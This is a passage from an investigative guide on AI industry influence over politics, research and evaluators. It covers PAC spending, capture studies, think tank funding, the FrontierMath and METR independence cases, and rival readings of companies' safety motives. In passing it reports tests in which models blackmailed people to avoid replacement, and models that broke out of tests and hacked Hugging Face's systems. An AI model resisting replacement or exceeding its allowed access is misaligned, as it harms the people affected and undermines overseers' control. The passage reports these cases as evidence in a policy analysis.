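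*The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6. Groups that want lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million, or 61 percent. This super PAC spending does not match what the head of one safety group told POGO in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

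| Total | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to election groups | Adds up donors on opposite sides; includes money not yet spent |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs | Leaves out state races and groups' other costs; final reports came later |
| About $37 million | Federal lobbying by three companies since January 2024 | Leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; covers every subject |

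The $72.3 million figure comes from a tracker run by Transformer. That publication belongs to the Tarbell Center, so it has an indirect link to the Future of Life Institute's money. Readers can check the figure against the election commission's filings.

A group can also back the winning side without having influenced the result. Gage reports that all eleven candidates opposed by two of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. If each candidate had started with an even chance, the probability of all eleven losing by luck would be about 0.05 percent (0.5¹¹). If each had already been 80 percent likely to lose, it would be about 9 percent (0.8¹¹). *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group said it was targeting competitive districts, which makes even odds a more reasonable assumption for the five candidates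 it opposed. But both calculations treat the races as independent, which they were not, since a national mood against AI would have hurt all eleven candidates at once.

A fairer test would compare targeted candidates with untargeted ones who had similar polls and similar views on AI. Even that would miss deterrence, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked may drop an AI bill before any group spends money on the legislator's own race. Investigators can look for deterrence by comparing when candidates changed what they said about AI with when groups announced their targets.

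### Coding documents for signs of capture

Early research on AI companies' influence relied on interviews with people who had seen it. In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 advocacy, ten academic capture and nine the management of information. These counts reflect what worried the experts and are a good guide to where to look. They don't measure how well each channel works, since an expert can easily name lobbying but may never have heard of a private briefing.

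Birhane and colleagues tried to study the subject more rigorously by coding documents. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, from lobbying and revolving doors to hyping technology and breaking the law. Two people read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw, for a final count of 249 instances.

Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same mechanisms in 35. The 35 articles with no overlap are more worrying than the low number of exact matches, because exact matches are hard to achieve when readers can choose several labels from a list of 27. The readers then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This corrects oversights, but it can't show that a different team would have reached the same 249 labels.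 A second team that didn't help write the list should code the same articles, and the researchers should report the agreement for each mechanism separately.

The choice of articles also affected the results. The first 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves because the articles concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits, but the researchers still selected them by the relevance of their titles.

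| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door | 24% | 5% |

The same people used the same list on both sets, yet lobbying appeared about 13 times as often in the first. Anyone quoting a frequency from this study should use the Reuters figures, which describe only Reuters articles. A reporter can't write about a private meeting that nobody disclosed, so some mechanisms may be more common than they appear in the count.

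Several of the labels also fit behaviour that many people wouldn't call capture. Disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them were among the most frequent labels, but a company can break copyright law without having any influence over the regulator. Another label covers governments that adopt the industry's framing, and a reader of a news story can rarely tell whether a minister who praises competitiveness got the idea from a lobbyist or already believed it.

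Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show its effect on regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore rests more on the wider literature and their own judgement than on the 249 instances. The list of 27 mechanisms is most useful as a set of prompts for an investigator, who can go through it for a single bill and look for documents that would confirm or exclude each mechanism.

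### Following evidence into a rule

Another approach is to check whether what people send to a regulator appears in the result. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments records which sources people cited to American agencies, but not what the agencies did with them, partly because many of the 40 consultations have not led to a rule.

Even so, it shows that universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did in comments of equal length. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations. An investigator who counts only comments signed by OpenAI or Google will therefore miss part of the industry's case.

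Thirty-eight organisations produced 55 percent of the self-citations in the study. Thirteen of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities. According to the paper's discussion, businesses cite their own research most often, but this contradicts the paper's figures, in which universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research they cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses.

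Studies of other fields have compared comments with final rules, with mixed results. Tran and colleagues recount that research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate effect, while studies that used software to analyse large numbers of comments found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what they got.

To trace company influence on an AI rule, an investigator would list the sources that the agency cites in the final version and remove those it probably found elsewhere. Suppose the agency cites 40 studies, 15 of which company comments had mentioned. Nine of the 15 were already in the draft, which the agency wrote before it received any comments, and universities had also submitted four of the other six. That leaves two studies that the agency may have learned about only from companies. The investigator can then read the passages that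 cite those two and see whether a duty changed between the draft and the final rule.

This method detects only influence that passes through the public file. If a company briefed officials before the draft appeared, its studies would be among the nine and would look like the agency's own research. Meeting logs and freedom of information requests can help establish when the agency first received them. Tran and colleagues used such requests to obtain 146 comments that were not public.

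### Matching a think tank to its funder

The same care with dates can make a suspicion about a think tank testable. For example, OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal law that would override state laws on AI, so its position is on record. Suppose OpenAI then gave a think tank a grant in January 2026. The grant and all the figures below are invented.

The investigator would collect everything the think tank published on state AI laws in the 18 months before and after the grant, including testimony, opinion articles and pages it has since deleted. Coders who can't see the dates or authors would mark whether each item supports overriding state laws. They would do the same for think tanks with similar politics and no AI company money. The politics need to be similar because, in research that Tran and colleagues cite, think tanks and congressional committees on opposite political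 sides had only 5 percent of the papers they cited in common.

| Items that support overriding state laws | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Funded think tank, all authors | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Authors who were there throughout | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Authors hired after the grant | none | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Similar think tanks without the money | 18 of 40 (45%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

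The think tank's support rose by 30 points, compared with 10 points elsewhere. But its existing authors also moved by only 10 points, so there is no sign that the money changed anybody's mind. The extra 20 points came entirely from new staff. Egeland and Pelopidas call this perspective filtering, the think tank version of industrial selection.

The investigator should next find out who paid for the new posts, when the think tank advertised them and whether the funder had a say in the appointments. If the think tank advertised the posts before the company offered any money, a change already under way may have attracted the company. The investigator should count people as well as papers, because two prolific recruits could have written all 14 items. The think tank's output on the subject grew by half while that of its peers stayed level, which is possible evidence of an agenda effect whatever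 the papers concluded.

When a think tank criticises an industry after giving up its money, the change in funding may not explain the criticism. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was among the top recipients of defence money from 2014 to 2018, but by 2023 it had decided to refuse such money. The Quincy Institute observes that Heritage's publications appear to reflect some of this independence, and quotes Heritage's president on his readiness to confront "well-connected defense contractors". But Heritage's campaigning arm had already opposed a $40 billion aid package for Ukraine in May 2022, so its politics may have changed before its funding did.

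## Judging evaluators and researchers who say they are independent

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still need its permission to test an unreleased model. Another can accept a fee and keep full control of what it publishes. When someone claims that a firewall protects a piece of research, an investigator should therefore look beyond the payment to the decisions that the company can still make:

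1. Who picks the question? A company that sets the dates, topics or model version can steer a study away from its worst problem. Ask for the original request and any later changes.
2. Who controls access? Ask what the researchers saw, for how long, and whether the company could stop them early.
3. Who may delay or edit publication? A right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to approve the text. Ask for the clause itself.
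4. What happens to future work after a bad result? Compare the researchers' contracts and access before and after their harshest report.
5. Do staff hold shares in the company or its competitors? Include options, spouses' holdings and the organisation's own investments.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress, announced a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, most of which were to stay secret so that companies couldn't train models on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

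Epoch AI's delay in disclosing OpenAI's involvement was partly due to their contract. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it, asked before the November launch, and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not disclose the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and was entitled to the solutions to all but 50.

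Those facts came out in January 2025, after a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that contributors had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that many had been unaware, and that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, so it can't blame OpenAI for that failure. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such agreements without waiting to be asked.

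The benchmark's page now has a notice about the funding. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats it next to its own chart, where people who never visit Epoch's site can see it. But the notice mentions only OpenAI's "exclusive access to a subset", which understates access to 250 of the 300 problems.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said at the time that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, but they have some evidence about Epoch's independence. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10 percent, lower than the score OpenAI had announced. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result that was awkward for its funder. It doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed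 from those behind OpenAI's score.

The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld can be used to test for cheating. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250 than on these 50, and competitors' models did not, that would suggest that OpenAI had used the answers. But for a model that solves about half the problems, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so the test would catch only heavy cheating.

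Mistakes in the benchmark can also help test whether a model has memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. A model that had memorised the old answers would repeat the wrong ones, which a model working out the problems would seldom reach. Epoch could publish how often each company's models gave those wrong answers.

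OpenAI has kept hiring Epoch. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind and xAI. It gives no prices for this work, though it itemises almost $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, so readers can't calculate how much Epoch depends on companies. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would let it do more when its work matters most. This gives it a small, disclosed financial interest in the industry's success.

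### What outside evaluators are paid and what they agree to

METR, the non-profit that helped to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. This counts against Bass's claim that METR depends financially on Good Ventures, though it doesn't refute it, because METR gives no amounts and mentions "many others". METR also receives money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

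METR does accept free use of companies' models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are probably a weaker inducement than cash. But few teams could afford the same work without them.

The terms METR accepts have varied. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and published its account in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies' internal use of AI, and the Hugging Face investigation followed that summer.

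| Engagement | Who set the scope | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's tests, published October 2025 | OpenAI gave guidelines on which recommendations were in scope | Approval of the whole post |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | METR designed the process, with companies' comments | No approval of the report; each company could remove its own non-public information |
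| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI chose the dates | Could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The pilot gave METR the most control over its text, but any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its own information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't know whether a fifth saw a harsh private report and left. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. That standard is sensible if METR also applied it to flattering claims, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

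OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to events from a period of less than three weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13, but Wijk and colleagues report that the agreed period began on June 26 and that they mostly studied the final week. The terms excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI did invite the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI's comments, and acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

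METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators can compare that list with the access any evaluator received.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks companies to pay market rates for evaluations, as they pay accountants. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation concerned, and turns down other grants from organisations it evaluates. It published these rules in the same month that it won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include OpenAI. A grant from a pooled fund may well comply with the rule on grants, but an investigator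 should ask how such rules treat company money that arrives through an intermediary.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that payment never depends on the result, and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But an excerpt from one of its contracts requires written approval before any publication and states no limit on the reasons for refusal. Another clause makes the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these excerpts, since an assessor might not have been free to.

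A company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) distinguishes several other arrangements. Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is released, or publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the report. A company may also promise in advance to reprint an independent report without cuts. This promise is the most useful arrangement for an evaluator with access to secret models, because the company makes it before anyone knows the result.

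Public cases of evaluators reporting bad results are mildly encouraging. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. The criticism did not end METR's access, since it published an assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic in October 2026. Epoch's low score for o3 did not end its work for OpenAI either. However, these are cases in which the relationship survived, and a company that quietly stops working with an evaluator leaves no public record of it. The narrowing of Apollo's OpenAI pilot became known only because Apollo complained publicly.

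### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known firewall in industry-funded science protects the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set it up in 1980, after years of fighting over each other's studies. EPA says it provides half of HEI's core funds, and carmakers provide most of the rest. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million.

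Both sponsors of the Health Effects Institute must agree on the members of its board. The board then appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by open competition and a separate one reviews the results, so nobody judges a project they picked. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, with the reviewers' commentary.

The strongest evidence that this works is that HEI has published results that hurt each of its main sponsors. In the 1990s, after a Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles to early deaths, industry groups demanded the raw data, which contained private medical information. Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. In 2000 the reanalysis largely confirmed the finding, which supported stricter limits on pollution from vehicles, among other sources. Two years later, HEI-funded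 researchers found that a software setting had inflated their estimate of deaths from daily pollution. HEI published the corrected analyses, which cut the estimate by about a third.

Carmakers behaved differently when they controlled the research body. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists BMW, which also helped Volkswagen and Daimler found a European research group in 2007. In 2014 that group paid for an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen fitted with software that lowered its emissions during tests.

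HEI has weaknesses too. Carmakers can block a candidate for the board, and outsiders have no list of those they blocked. HEI can also be slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's auditors, found that HEI had completed four projects and had 49 under way. In 1999 an HEI panel judged that the existing studies of workers could not support a numerical estimate of the cancer risk from diesel exhaust. Another panel accepted newer studies for that purpose only in 2015. Both panels may have been right, but such delays benefit manufacturers, and AI models change much faster than engines.

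The model also needs a government that will keep paying. HEI lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development among its sponsors, but the EPA said in July 2025 that it would close that office. An AI version would have the same problem, and a government that wants its own companies to win might do little to offset their influence.

### Whether disclosure helps

In 2026 more than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking journals to require authors to declare ties to AI companies. It also asks for declarations about past papers and close personal relationships with company employees. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, supports the main request but calls the other two excessive.

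One objection to the letter is that readers can check a philosophical argument for themselves, unlike an experiment. The essay answers that readers can't see which questions an author avoided, or whether a funder chose the author for views they already held. It then argues that the conflicts of interest are not significant in practice, because most philosophical work on AI is critical and journals reward criticism. That may be true of the field as a whole, but the reader of a single paper still needs to know who paid for it.

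Disclosure can also make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more for an accurate guess suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who were paid more for a high guess suggested $20.16 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive and $24.16 when the guesser did.

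The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra $4, so their guesses were worse than if they hadn't known. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and that disclosure made them feel freer to mislead. Scientists have more reason for restraint than the advisers in the experiment, since rivals can check their work and they have reputations to lose. But their readers still have to judge how much to discount what they say. In unusually frank notes, METR tells readers that working relationships affected its reports, but not how much to adjust for this.

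Editors can't assume that reviewers will adjust for declared interests either. In a trial that Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues published in 2019, a medical journal randomly gave some reviewers the authors' declarations of interest. Those reviewers rated the papers about the same as reviewers who hadn't seen the declarations.

The better argument for disclosure is that it may change what people agree to. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The philosophers' rule might therefore do the most good before anyone writes a paper. For that to happen, journals would have to check declarations, since most of the social media papers with industry ties never declared them.

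### How to pay auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and an official body to supervise the auditors. It leaves open who should pay for audits, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

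Staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch helped write the proposal. METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators are thus helping to write the rules for judging evaluators, as company engineers do on standards committees. Waiting periods and compulsory disclosure would make the evaluators' own business harder, which counts in their favour.

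An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how payment affects auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. The experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself.

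Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends a similar pool, which frontier developers would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling the money would stop a company from rewarding a particular assessor. But the Forum's board is made up entirely of company representatives, and the AI Safety Fund has already lost its outside administrator, so someone other than the Forum would need to assign the work. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would also stop companies from steering jobs to assessors they like.

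These questions are urgent because six developers have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that European officials were still collecting views on independence requirements in the summer.

### What an outsider can verify

| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
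| The researchers chose the question | The published scope, compared with the access they have requested elsewhere | Subjects that the company ruled out in private |
| They had enough access | The models, records and days that they list | That the company showed them everything relevant |
| The company couldn't alter the findings | The contract clause, if published; notes on redactions | What the company removed; changes of tone |
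| A bad result has no consequences | Later contracts and reports | Offers of work that never came |
| Staff have no stake in the company | The conflict policy; investments that the organisation reports | Private shareholdings |
| The funding is independent | Donor lists, tax returns | Donors it doesn't name; the value of free access |

Much of the information in the right-hand column stays confidential for ordinary commercial reasons. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, lists relationships with laboratories and funding among the information METR may restrict to certain staff. An evaluator could let a third party, such as a government institute, compare the uncut report with the published one and state whether the cuts changed the conclusions. It could also publish a list of every engagement it started, including those a company ended early, and ask staff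 to declare their shares to someone outside the organisation.

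## Does AI safety research serve the industry? The rival readings

Many people think the AI industry's money and public statements distort the debate on safety. Some of them believe companies exaggerate the danger, and others believe companies play it down. Readers can check each view's predictions against what companies did from 2024 to 2026.

### Four views of the same industry

On the diversion view, talk of extreme risk makes AI products sound powerful, distracts from the harm they do today and leaves large firms in charge of the remedy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) traces this strategy to 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium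 on new language models, which none of them observed. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed that the message worked, rather than planning it in secret.

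Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a version that does not rely on talk of extinction. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. The companies also describe the science of testing as young, which makes binding law look premature. Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are useless, and a test that works well can still help a company argue against a law.

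On the delay view, companies and their allies play down the risk and demand more proof before any rule, as tobacco companies did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected to a California AI bill because there was "little scientific evidence" of the mass casualties it was meant to prevent. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes another argument for delay, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

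People who ask for evidence are not necessarily helping the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that they are a varied group. The group includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* criticises companies for overselling their products.

On the lobby view, safety groups are themselves a funded interest that wants control of the field. Rozen's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, blames public alarm on advocacy campaigns and media coverage that follow such a playbook. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing network in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more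 power.

On the good-faith view, companies fund safety work because they need it or believe in it. A chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and some of these companies' leaders have worried about AI for most of their careers.

| View | Binding laws | Unwelcome findings | Dissenting staff | Who gains from a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Companies accept rules on remote catastrophe and resist rules on present harms | They publish results that make models look powerful and bury the rest | They tolerate prophets of catastrophe, but not people who expose present harms | Large developers |
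| Delay | Companies oppose nearly every binding rule | They withhold evidence of serious risk | They silence critics | The public; companies gain from having no rule |
| Lobby | Safety groups and their corporate allies seek the same laws | They publicise alarming results and neglect reassuring ones | Alarmed staff work with campaigners | Safety groups, evaluators and the companies allied with them |
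| Good faith | Companies support rules that cost them something | They publish results that hurt them | Critics keep their jobs and shares | The public, while developers bear most of the cost |

A developer publishing alarming research is consistent with every view except delay, so it does little to show which view is right. Cases where the views' predictions differ are more informative.

### Binding laws

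California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a good early test because it addressed catastrophic risk, the danger AI executives had warned about most loudly. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, required safety plans, and let the state sue developers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, contrasts this resistance with the government's willingness to build its safety institute around industry expertise.

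Anthropic's position was less clear-cut. It asked for weaker enforcement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge read his remark as an argument for hands-off regulation. But in August 2024, after the sponsor narrowed the bill, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

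The two companies have continued to disagree:

| Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California SB 1047: safety plans and liability | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave guarded approval |
| August–September 2025 | California SB 53: published safety frameworks | Asked the state to accept certain federal or European agreements instead | Endorsed |
| April 2026 | Illinois SB 3444: protection from liability for catastrophes | Supported | Opposed |

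The Illinois bill would have shielded developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that this covered cases in which AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing it is better evidence of good faith than supporting a law that mainly burdened its rivals would have been. OpenAI's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with the idea that it thinks the danger is imaginary, since such a shield is worth most to a company that thinks a disaster is possible. OpenAI's position suggests that a company can believe its own warnings and still try to avoid paying for the harm.

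By September 2026, some executives were asking for more regulation than the government wanted. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown included a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed executives' calls for federal regulation as a "hoax". Sacks added that new rules were unnecessary because developers would be liable for problems their products caused. The delay view does not predict this split, at least not for Anthropic.

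OpenAI still partly fits the delay view. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the world should accept some harm from AI for the sake of its benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that Altman and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation. OpenAI's president was helping to fund a group that campaigns against most AI rules.

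Europe is a poor example of diversion. The final AI Act of 2024 kept the 2021 proposal's rules on present harms such as discrimination and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Alarm about future models therefore appears to have added to companies' obligations. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the rules on high-risk uses, its main reasons were simplicity and competitiveness, which fits the delay view better.

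The public does not seem to be easily distracted from current harms either. In survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this result does not show whether such stories affect funding or regulators' priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another step in the argument, the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the worry.

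### Unwelcome findings

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which its own Claude Opus 4 and several competitors' models often resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The scenario was artificial, but the headlines were unflattering. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of tests and gained access to real computer systems. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations. These cases count against the simplest form of the delay view, in which companies hide evidence of serious risk. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept its break-in secret for long, because the company its agents had attacked knew about it.

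Someone who sees safety research as a diversion can answer that all these findings make the models look formidable. Findings about ordinary users are a better test because they are rarely good advertising. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI published this estimate while the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing it. It presented the figure alongside evidence that a new model handled such conversations better, so the publication was also a defence.

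In December 2025, however, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. If the report is right, the company was more open about the risk of rogue models than about the risk to jobs, as the diversion view predicts.

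A few striking publications can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know what each company chose not to release. In a lawsuit, lawyers could ask for a dated list of completed studies. Suppose a company had finished 20 studies of loss of control and 20 of harm to users, and had published 15 of the first and 5 of the second. If the studies were of similar quality, that would be much stronger evidence of diversion than any speech about extinction.

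### Dissenting staff

In 1983 Philip Morris made one of its scientists, Victor DeNoble, withdraw a paper on nicotine's addictiveness in rats, and closed his laboratory the next year. AI companies have also tried to restrain their critics. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise it and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after a public outcry. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms.

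More recently, Anthropic has allowed some public dissent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused them of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

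Some sceptics regard warnings from AI companies as advertising, and Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave a company that was about to sell shares to the public, which supports his denial. But an investigator should find out why he gave it up. If he had to choose between his shares and his freedom to speak, Anthropic was less tolerant than Amodei's reply suggests. If he lost only shares that he had not yet earned, as most people who leave a company do, the loss is weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude to critics.

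Coxon warned about catastrophe, so tolerance of his views is consistent with both the diversion reading and the good-faith reading. An investigator could test which is right by comparing his treatment with that of employees who complain about present harms, such as biased models or harm to children. The investigator should also check in a year whether Hubinger still has the same role.

Companies may treat outside critics differently. In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a youth-led group that had supported the bill SB 53. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued to challenge it. It is reasonable to ask who funds a campaign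 group, but OpenAI also wanted Encode's messages about the bill, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career.

The subpoenas also count against the idea that companies and safety groups form a single network. The Foundation for Freedom Online is right that donors, evaluators and developers have many ties, and that evaluators get more work when a law requires evaluations. But OpenAI was using the courts against some of these groups, and other groups have attacked Anthropic by name. METR, which the foundation calls Anthropic's "favored" evaluator, has publicly criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports.

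### Who gains from a rule, and who pays

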